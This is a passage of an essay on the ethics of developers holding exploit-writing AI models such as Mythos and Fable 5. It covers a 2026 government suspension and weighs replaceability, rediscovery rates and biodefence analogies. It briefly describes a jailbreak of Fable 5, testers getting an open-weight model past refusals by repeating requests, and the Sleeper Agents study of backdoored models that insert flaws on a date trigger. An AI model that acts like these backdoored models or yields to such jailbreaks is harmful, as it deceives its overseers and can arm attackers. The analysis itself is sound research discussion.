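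Trust had already broken down over Mythos. In The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, two administration officials said that Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, and that officials had approved it. They later learned that about 50 more had received access, and said that Anthropic took days to name them. Anthropic quickly revoked access for one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld any partner's name, and said it had shared the name with national security partners.

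Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed both the government's evidence and its remedy. The government had described the problem only verbally. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had found a few minor flaws that were already known. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

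The government and Anthropic also disagree about the final hours. A senior official told Politico that the government had begged the company for hours to cooperate and that export controls were "a last resort". Someone familiar with Anthropic's position said that the White House had simply given the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June, after 18 days, he lifted the controls altogether. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

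### Who had the better case

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested Amazon's technique, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of them, and every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted more innocent work. The company added that testers at the Commerce Department considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

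If Anthropic's account is right, the order failed the test of necessity, at least for Fable 5, because the government could have asked for the filter and given Anthropic a few days to build it. But an outsider has no good way to choose between this account and the opposing one, which comes mostly from anonymous officials. Those officials say the National Security Agency saw a serious vulnerability, while Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers did not.

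The government had a stronger case over Mythos 5 than over Fable 5, although Amazon's report added little to it, because a way round Fable 5's safeguards adds no danger to a model that has fewer safeguards to begin with. The main concern with Mythos 5 was who had it, and according to officials, the company couldn't or wouldn't tell them promptly. An official who suspects that a hostile state is about to get such a tool has some reason to act before she is certain, because she can restore access later but can't recover a stolen exploit. Anthropic had reasoned similarly when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Even so, the order cut off every defender using Mythos 5, when the government could have demanded that Anthropic suspend only the recipients that officials hadn't approved.

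Neither side rejected public authority in principle. In its statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The United States had no such process in June. President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to decide how to identify models for extra scrutiny, and an official was already accusing Anthropic of failing to comply with the order.

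Without published standards, people also could not rule out worse motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This does not prove that the June order was a punishment, and officials had other reasons to offer. But Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reported in October that Michael, a Pentagon official, saw the controls as a way to rein in AI companies and ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. Officials can use the same power to protect the public from a leak and to discipline a company that won't cooperate with them.

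The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of partners that the government approved. OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

### Governments as holders

The democratic argument for public authority is that voters can remove a government that protects them badly, but not a company's board. This is a good argument for American voters. But the hospital patient lives abroad, and moving the decision from San Francisco to Washington would only transfer it between two institutions she can't influence.

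The June order shows that her worry is realistic. It restricted access by nationality, regardless of how careful users were, so it barred even careful engineers in allied countries. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, reports that many close allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. American organisations were the first to regain access, starting on 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the rest of its partners, at home and abroad.

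A government also has a conflict of interest, which may be more dangerous than the company's. Mint points out that the United States has long kept software flaws secret, including flaws in American software that people use abroad, so that it can break into adversaries' systems. Every flaw that Project Glasswing repairs is one fewer for American spies to use. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency pushed for export controls in June, while others in the administration urged caution. No one has shown that these agencies wanted to preserve their own stock of flaws. But a government that held a model like Mythos would be tempted to keep each new flaw secret, and whenever it did, hospitals that use the affected software would stay vulnerable.

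Anthropic wants to sell the repair, so it at least has a commercial reason to see the flaw fixed. A public holder would need a rule to make sure flaws were fixed, such as a duty to report every flaw to the software's maker within a fixed time. The agency enforcing it would have to be separate from those that break into foreign networks. Even then, foreigners would have to take the holder's word that it was obeying the rule.

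### An independent body

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that "in the medium term, an independent, third-party body" might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects. The body would bring together private and public organisations and could, in principle, avoid both the company's interest in sales and the state's interest in attack.

Anthropic proposed an independent body to host the work of securing software, which could mean no more than a place where partners exchange information. It didn't offer to let the body decide who gets access to the model or whether to keep it. In October the company moved the Glasswing members into its own Cyber Verification Program. Its notice of the change didn't mention an independent body, though six months may be too soon to expect one.

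A body that met the legitimacy objection would need the power to refuse requests and to order the developer to withdraw a partner's access or stop running the model. Its funding couldn't depend on its decisions, so it couldn't be financed by a share of access fees. Those who bear the risk without using the model, such as hospitals and volunteer maintainers, would need seats on it, and it would have to give reasons to those it turned down. The developer could keep the only copy of the model and carry out the body's decisions, so that there would be no second copy to steal.

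Such a body would depend on the developer for most of what it knew, unless it had technical staff good enough to check. It would also have to be quick. The White House issued an order about a day after Amazon's warning, and a committee that met quarterly would have been too slow. The body could save time by agreeing in advance on how to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account of the facts, the June jailbreak would have scored low on at least the first of these. The scale is sensible, but the companies drafting it sell AI models or have early access to them, so an independent body would have to be free to rewrite it.

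A body independent of the company would still be subject to the state. If such a body had been running Project Glasswing from Washington in June, it too would have had to obey Lutnick's letter. It would be an improvement for the patient abroad only if several governments, including the American one, had first agreed to be bound by its decisions.

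## Whether others would build the same capability anyway

If an independent body ordered a developer to delete its model, the developer could reply that this would achieve nothing, because another company would soon have one just as capable. The developer would be making the replaceability argument, that holding a dangerous capability does little wrong if someone else would soon have it anyway. Arms exporters have long used this argument. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, as saying in 2002 that if Britain shut down its defence industry, someone else would supply the same arms.

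The prediction might be false, and even a true prediction might not be much of an excuse.

### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who could take a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist would prefer that nobody did this work but knows that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas chamber supervisor could say the same. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse from them, yet people who judge actions by their consequences find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

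*Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the essay, explains that Glover thought an action that really made no difference would not be wrong, but that people often underestimate the difference they make. One cause is what he calls a size illusion. For example, someone who rescues one person from a famine has saved a life, even though the famine has hardly changed.

People also overlook harm when it is spread thinly. Glover imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one plate, he has obviously harmed someone. Suppose instead that each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager notices the loss of any one bean, but they all go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the total harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility.

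Risks from AI holdings can add up in a similar way, because each company that keeps an exploit-writing model creates another copy that someone could steal. The weapons laboratory has one job to fill, so another scientist replaces the one who refuses, but AI developers don't replace each other like this. Anthropic built Mythos Preview and OpenAI built its own models, so thieves now have two companies to target. A holding's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what would exist without it, is therefore above zero even when a rival has an equal model, though it would be close to zero if anyone could download an equal model.

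Glover doesn't think it helps to give the scientist the common reply, "What would happen if everyone did the same?" The philosopher David Lyons had argued that the question must include all the relevant circumstances, so the scientist should ask what would happen if everyone took such jobs when an equally qualified person would otherwise take them. Nothing would change. We could forbid the scientist to consider what others will do, but that rule can produce terrible advice. A country that followed it in a nuclear stand-off might disarm alone and be destroyed.

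Glover prefers to consider the other effects of the choice. A scientist who refuses the job can do useful research instead. His refusal may make colleagues think less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A leading AI company that gave up a profitable model because of its dangers would probably influence far more people than one chemist. But Glover admits that such effects don't always settle the matter, for example when an unknown scientist has a large family to support and no other job. Anthropic also claims that staying in the field has good side effects, including its influence on other companies.

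### When every developer has the same excuse

Suppose three companies could each finish a hacking model this spring, while the next company would need another 18 months. Each of the three can truthfully say that such a model would arrive in spring even if it stopped work. But if all three stopped, everyone else would gain 18 months. That excuse shows only that no company could secure the delay alone. A company that relies on it should seriously try to get the others to stop too, as Amodei began to do when he called on the industry to slow down.

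Even if others would soon build the same capability, a developer can do harm by building it first. If its work puts a hacking model in criminals' hands one month earlier, people suffer an extra month of attacks. The fact that attacks will continue for years doesn't make that extra month any less harmful.

Some people object to taking part even when refusing would not change the outcome. Glover discusses the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who thought that a decent person should refuse to take part in lies even if lies came to rule the world. He also discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a traveller who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners. If the traveller shoots one himself, the soldiers will free the others. Williams thought it was not obvious that he should, because it matters morally who does the killing. Glover replies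 that a traveller who refused would keep his hands clean but let nineteen people die whom he could have saved. We can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think he chose wrongly.

Glover's reply helps a developer only if it saves people by taking part, as the traveller does. The scientist who takes the weapons job saves nobody. Even a developer that repairs a lot of software differs from the traveller, because the prisoner the traveller shoots would have died anyway, whereas a leaked model could injure people who would otherwise have been safe.

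Predicting something can also help make it true. Glover describes how a currency collapses when people lose confidence in it, because fewer people buy it and confidence falls further. If everyone believes that hacking models are inevitable, investors will fund more of them, engineers will see no point in refusing to build them, and governments may not bother to set limits. The belief can also be wrong, as Szilard's fear of a German atomic bomb turned out to be.

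Glover thought that someone might consistently follow a moral view while keeping it secret, if most people would misuse it. AI companies can't keep the replaceability argument secret, because they make it in public and every rival can repeat it.

### The security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one country's preparations for defence frighten others into arming themselves. The others often can't tell whether the preparations are really for defence, so everyone may end up less safe.

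Rohlf (2024), in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, applies the idea to AI and computer security. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, but thinks this could cause trouble because hacking gives small, poor states a cheap way to spy on or attack much richer ones. If AI made those attacks far more expensive, these states might race to build similar systems or try to steal them. Rohlf doesn't consider this inevitable, and he notes that AI may for a while create more weaknesses in software than it removes.

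A restricted model is especially likely to cause this kind of fear. A foreign government can't see whether an American company's partners are using it to fix their own systems or to study someone else's. Anthropic's wish for a "decisive lead" over rival states gives that government more reason to worry. Anthropic could offer some reassurance by promptly reporting flaws to foreign software makers, who could check whether the reports were useful.

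The security dilemma also undermines the replaceability argument. If a foreign laboratory builds a hacking model because an American company built one, the American company can't excuse itself by saying the laboratory would have built one anyway. Most rivals probably also want to sell coding assistants, but fear could still make them move faster.

### How soon rivals caught up

A developer that says its rivals are close behind weakens its claim to be giving defenders a head start. If others will have an equal model next week, holding one now adds little danger but gives defenders only a week to prepare. A two-year lead gives defenders much more time, but then the developer can hardly argue that someone else would soon have built the model.

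In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies might release the models without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI had already caught up when Anthropic made the forecast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested for hacking. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-stage attacks. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. It dates the jumps in ability shown by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both to April 2026.

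By December, the replaceability argument had proved right about one major rival, OpenAI. But that was still short of "many", and AISI's results for GPT-5.5 don't show that a third company had caught up. Anthropic's forecast still had six months to run. OpenAI also restricted its most permissive cyber models, so its success did not by itself end the defenders' head start over criminals.

### Open-weight models

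A capable open-weight model would give criminals their best opportunity. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, some of which would normally require an expert with ten years' experience, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to this result because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

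Safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused a task but complied after they repeated the request a few times. Open-weight models were also cheaper. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

Other estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) used outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away (Fadilpašić,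 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*).

If the lag of 4 to 7 months had held, an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned that it could not predict this from its results. GLM-5.2 had matched models released before the April jump, and open-weight developers might need longer to match the jump. AISI planned to test another model, Kimi K3, once its developer published the weights.

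By early December, the first Glasswing partners had had Mythos Preview for eight months, longer than AISI's highest estimate of the lag. By then, a careful defender should have assumed that the head start might be over. The individuals Anthropic began admitting in October may have had very little head start.

### Whether the leaders sped their rivals up

OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after the Glasswing launch, too soon to have developed it in response. Anthropic's announcement may have affected when OpenAI released the model and how it described it, but probably not whether OpenAI could build it.

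The later models are harder to judge. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber four months after the launch. That is long enough for one company's success to change what another decides to train, but the dates alone don't prove that it did.

The narrowing gap between open and closed models doesn't settle the question either. AISI had reported in December 2025 that the general gap had been shrinking for two years, so Anthropic's announcement can't have started that trend, though it may have added to it by making other developers hurry.

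Announcements can speed up rivals even if they contain no technical secrets. Once Anthropic said that general coding skill had produced a powerful hacking model, other developers knew that the approach worked. The company could have reduced this effect by saying less, but then it would have given defenders less warning.

### How often two people find the same flaw

A rival with an equally good model might still find different flaws. Fixing a flaw protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. If attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, defenders could fix thousands and still leave most of the flaws attackers find unfixed.

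Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the overlap. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. After a year, other people had found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, although about a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

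*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a Harvard study, covered more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Different people had independently reported the same flaw in 12.7% of cases. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

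These figures are revised because the first version counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing software generated and repeat reports from the same person. Two of the researchers, Herr and Schneier, admitted the error in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) and withdrew a claim about what their rates implied for the National Security Agency's secret stock of flaws.

The RAND and Harvard rates differ partly because they cover different periods. RAND's 5.7% is for a single year, and The Intercept (2017) reports that the figure rises to 40% over the full 14 years. The Harvard rates cover all the repeat reports in each set of records, and the Chrome records span about eight years.

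The flaws were also different. RAND's came from specialists who looked for exploitable flaws and mostly kept them secret. Harvard's came from reports to software makers, some of which pay outsiders to search the same popular products. People are more likely to find the same flaw when many of them search the same product.

Both studies probably undercount the flaws that spies or criminals have also found and kept secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND counted only discoveries that became public, when the secret ones are the real worry. The Harvard study has this problem too, because a criminal who finds a flaw in Chrome is unlikely to report it to Google.

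### What AI search changes

The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, now receive reports of the same security flaw from different people far more often. Willy Tarreau, who is on the team that handles these reports, described the change in a March 2026 comment, *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026). The team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, and was now getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. It was also seeing duplicates every day, with different people reporting the same flaw, which he called "something that never happened before".

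He wrote this a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so restricted access to that model can't explain the change. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people finding the same things with the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes new Linux guidance that several researchers tend to find the same flaw at once when they use AI, "often on the same day". The guidance now requires people to report such flaws publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Keeping a report private makes less sense if several other people have probably found the same flaw.

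The Linux maintainers haven't published a rate to compare with the 2017 figures. The overlap may also be greatest for flaws that widely available tools can find. A flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find may stay hidden until attackers get an equally good model, but many attackers could then find it within days.

If so, repairs made during the head start are worth more than the 2017 rates suggest, because attackers would probably have found many of the same flaws later. Delaying a report also becomes more dangerous, because a developer that uses such a model to find a serious flaw can't rely on RAND's average of 6.9 years before someone else finds it.

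## Whether defence requires the dangerous capability itself

Repairs made during a head start are more valuable if attackers would soon have found the same flaws. To meet the necessity condition, a developer must also show that safer means would not have got those flaws repaired. Claude Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at finding flaws and writing exploits, but defenders don't need the two skills equally.

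### What the strongest model adds

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's technical case. They had Opus 4.6, which was publicly available at the time, try to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

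The difference in finding flaws was smaller, so the ability that improved most is the one attackers want most. The researchers say that Mythos Preview finds more flaws, and more serious ones, but that public models are also very good at this. They think a software project new to such tools could probably find hundreds of flaws with public models.

Defenders also have some use for the ability to write exploits. Cloudflare, which tested Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner, found that earlier models would describe an interesting bug and stop, leaving it unclear whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could chain several minor bugs into one serious attack, which shows engineers what to fix first. A working exploit also proves that a reported flaw is real. There is an easier way to prove memory errors, where a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't,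 because a standard checking tool catches the faulty access. Opus 4.6 could hardly write exploits, yet all 112 bugs that Anthropic sent to Firefox from its tests with the model were real.

Anthropic argues that the most important software needs the strongest search for vulnerabilities before attackers have a model equal to Mythos Preview, though it doesn't claim that defenders can do nothing without the model. In the long run it expects defenders to gain more than attackers, as they did from fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes.

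### AISLE's challenge

Soon after the Glasswing launch, the security firm AISLE claimed that much smaller models could do much of the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested them on Anthropic's main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take complete control of some machines over a network. He gave eight models only the function (a short block of code) that contained the flaw, explained which data came from outside, and asked whether the code was secure. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

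Mythos Preview had to find the function itself. Anthropic's researchers put it in a sealed environment with a whole program and told it to find a vulnerability. It ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate copies of the model then searched different files. This is much harder than recognising a flaw in a function that has already been picked out. Fort acknowledged that his test didn't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw unaided, but he claimed that a well-designed system could narrow the search for them.

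The small models also raised false alarms. Fort tested six of them three times each on the repaired function, and only one recognised every time that the code was safe. Only one of eight models fully worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a penetration tester, points out that the prompt had hinted at where to look.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the entire file containing each flaw. None found either flaw reliably in eight attempts. When the testers supplied only the faulty FreeBSD function, the three leading closed models recognised the kind of flaw every time. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, so both, like Anthropic, have a commercial interest in the answer.

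In *System Over Model*, Fort then tried a search without hand-picking the function. He built a simple scanner that passed every file to a cheap model, which also did a first round of filtering out false alarms. With GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model, the scanner caught the known FreeBSD flaw in two runs out of three and correctly ignored the repaired version in all three. He already knew about this flaw, so a scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the system, is better evidence. It covered about 35,000 files and left hundreds of possible bugs. Reviewers checked the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and found several real bugs, one of which a FreeBSD maintainer soon confirmed. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100.

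That result shows that a useful search for bugs doesn't require a restricted model, but not that cheap models find everything Mythos Preview does. Fort did not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw, and he expected his scanner to miss many of the complex bugs that AISLE's full system had found.

Results on other software are mixed. According to the penetration tester's review, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in cURL, where other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more. In Firefox, it found 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in April, after Opus 4.6 had already searched parts of the browser. This is probably the best evidence that the stronger model was needed, although more runs of the weaker one might have found some of the same flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* reported that an open-weight model costing $4.29 a run did better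 than Mythos on a common type of flaw that lets one user open another's records, though the testers scored Mythos by a different method.

A hospital supplier that has never scanned its code with a public model therefore does not yet need a restricted one. Anthropic already sells a scanner, Claude Security, that runs on its public models. The necessity condition favours using such tools first and saving Mythos-class models for important code where those tools no longer find vulnerabilities.

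### Safer languages and faster patching

Programmers can also prevent flaws. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which leave the programmer to manage memory correctly. Languages such as Rust catch most memory errors before the program runs.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google found one potential memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust in its Android phone software, and fixed it before release. Android's older C and C++ code had about a thousand per million lines. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw, but even with 49 more, Rust would have only a hundredth as many flaws per line as the C and C++ code. Developers can benefit without rewriting everything because, as Google's *Eliminating memory safety vulnerabilities* (2024) explains, most flaws are in new or recently changed code.

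Anthropic's main examples, however, were flaws that had survived in old code for decades. Writing new code in a safer language doesn't fix those flaws or prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as showing one patient's records to another. Mythos Preview also found a memory error in software written in a memory-safe language, in a section where the programmer had bypassed the usual checks. Because rewriting old code takes years, safer languages are more an alternative to holding the next generation of models than to holding this one.

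Faster patching would help immediately, without requiring anyone to hold a dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours, a job that used to take weeks. A clinic that installs updates once a month is then exposed for most of the month, no matter how many flaws Anthropic's partners find. Automatic updates would shorten that exposure.

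There are also too few people to do the repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic had collected 23,019 possible flaws from 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, maintainers had received 1,596 reports, and 97 fixes had gone into the software. Another month of searching would not have protected anyone until people worked through that backlog. Anthropic had committed far more to Project Glasswing in usage credits than in donations to open-source security groups. Partners can use the credits to write patches, but volunteers still have to check those patches.

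Faster patching can't fix a flaw that nobody has found, so defenders still have to search for flaws. But the case for widening access to the strongest model is weaker while repairs lag so far behind discovery.

### Keeping the last smallpox virus

Nobody could have compared Mythos Preview with weaker models if Anthropic hadn't built it. This suggests another argument for holding dangerous capabilities, which is that people have to create or keep a danger to understand it. Biologists have debated this for decades.

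Smallpox killed up to 30% of those who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, but two high-security laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep variola, the virus that causes it. In 1996 WHO's member states decided to destroy these stocks in June 1999. They later allowed the laboratories to keep them temporarily for research. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, in 2024 the member states again endorsed keeping the stocks, and they plan another review by 2029.

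In *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, Lane (2011) argued for destroying the American and Russian stocks of smallpox virus. He wrote that the approved research had largely achieved its aims, which included safer vaccines, better tests and antiviral drugs, and that other states might use the stocks to justify programmes of their own. He added that once the known stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate.

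In *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, Weinstein (2011) replied that scientists were only beginning to understand how the virus alters the human immune response, and that learning more might require the intact virus. In *Are We There Yet?*, Damon, Damaso and McFadden (2014) also considered the research unfinished. Damon worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which holds the American stock. She may still be right, but an institution that depends on a programme is badly placed to decide when it should end.

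Lane's point about new cases turned out to be too strong. In 2014 staff of the US Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus, more than 60 years old, in a laboratory on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* concludes that destroying the official stocks would be pointless, given this discovery and the fact that scientists have built the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. But the possibility of synthesis also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, because a laboratory that could rebuild the virus in an emergency has less need to store it.

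The research did produce drugs and vaccines, so keeping the smallpox stocks for a while was justified. The reasons for keeping them have since widened from developing tests, drugs and vaccines for smallpox to include mpox, a related disease that WHO's committee now also cites. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, the People's Health Movement complained that WHO was approving more smallpox projects just as its own review found little left to do. An AI developer that keeps a dangerous model for research should therefore state which results would complete the work, before the researchers who depend on the model think of further uses for it.

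### Making a threat in order to assess it

Some biodefence programmes build what an enemy might build. In September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described three secret American projects in the New York Times. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled with harmless material. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. Another Pentagon agency planned to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly engineered to defeat vaccines.

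Supporters said that officials couldn't judge a threat, or test a vaccine against it, by guessing. The factory made only a harmless relative of anthrax, but it showed how easily a small team could buy what it needed. In *Biodefense Crossing the Line* (2004), Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel warned that such work could breach the treaty banning biological weapons and look to other countries like an offensive programme. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. Their objection was strongest against the bomblet, because the treaty allows some work on germs for protection but has no such exception for weapons to deliver them.

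A harmless substitute could be used to answer the question about buying equipment for the factory, but not to test whether a vaccine worked against the real anthrax strain. Necessity permits the dangerous version only when a harmless substitute can't answer the question and the answer would change what someone does.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or does more harm. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately made versions of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person.

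Some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could spread this way between mammals, and the experiments showed that it could. Defenders of the work said that the mutations would tell health officials which wild strains to watch and which vaccines to prepare. Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani disagreed in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They wrote that scientists could instead study single viral proteins or compare strains that had already infected people. They also doubted that the list of mutations would be much use, because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains and because few countries test enough animals to catch a dangerous strain in time.

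Both sides had a point. Making the virus may well have been the only way to prove that it could exist. But the researchers also had to show that protecting people required this proof, and other ways of protecting them looked better.

Estimates of the risk differ enormously. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) used past infections among laboratory staff to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll to get between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier (2015) took account of his own laboratory's extra precautions and put the expected wait for a pandemic at more than 33 billion years. His figure depends on every precaution working as designed, while theirs may be too high for an unusually careful laboratory.

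The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and commissioned a formal assessment. Gryphon Scientific's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) compared altered viruses with their natural counterparts, partly because records of laboratory accidents were too poor to support absolute estimates. It found that only some alterations would make an accident much worse. Michael Selgelid's accompanying ethical analysis included a requirement that researchers choose a safer study if it would be equally useful. When funding resumed in 2017, new federal rules made this a condition of funding, so officials could fund a project only if no feasible, equally effective and less risky method would answer the same question.

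Policy changed again on 5 May 2025, the day before broader rules were due to take effect. President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. It also called for a suspension of such research at home until the government had a new policy, due within 120 days. The NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, but the government missed the September deadline for the new policy. A blanket suspension is safer than careless approval, but it also stops projects that would have passed the necessity test.

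### Dangerous AI models made for research

AI developers have several ways of creating dangers to study. The most common is to test whether a new model can do something harmful, such as break into a simulated network. Such tests can create real dangers. Carlini and colleagues tested models on real software because a model might have memorised the answers to exercises based on known flaws. Each time a model succeeded, Anthropic learned of a real flaw in the software, and sometimes had a working exploit for it, and had to keep both secret until the maintainers had fixed the flaw.

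A model that refuses dangerous requests may score badly on a test of dangerous capabilities even though it has them. Developers therefore keep research versions without the usual safeguards, often called "helpful-only" models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI went further. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, they trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Anyone who downloaded the model could try the same, and counting refusals could not show what it would do once somebody removed its safeguards. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of this result.

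Researchers also train models to be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers don't want. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against prompts that provoked it sometimes taught a model to hide it better.

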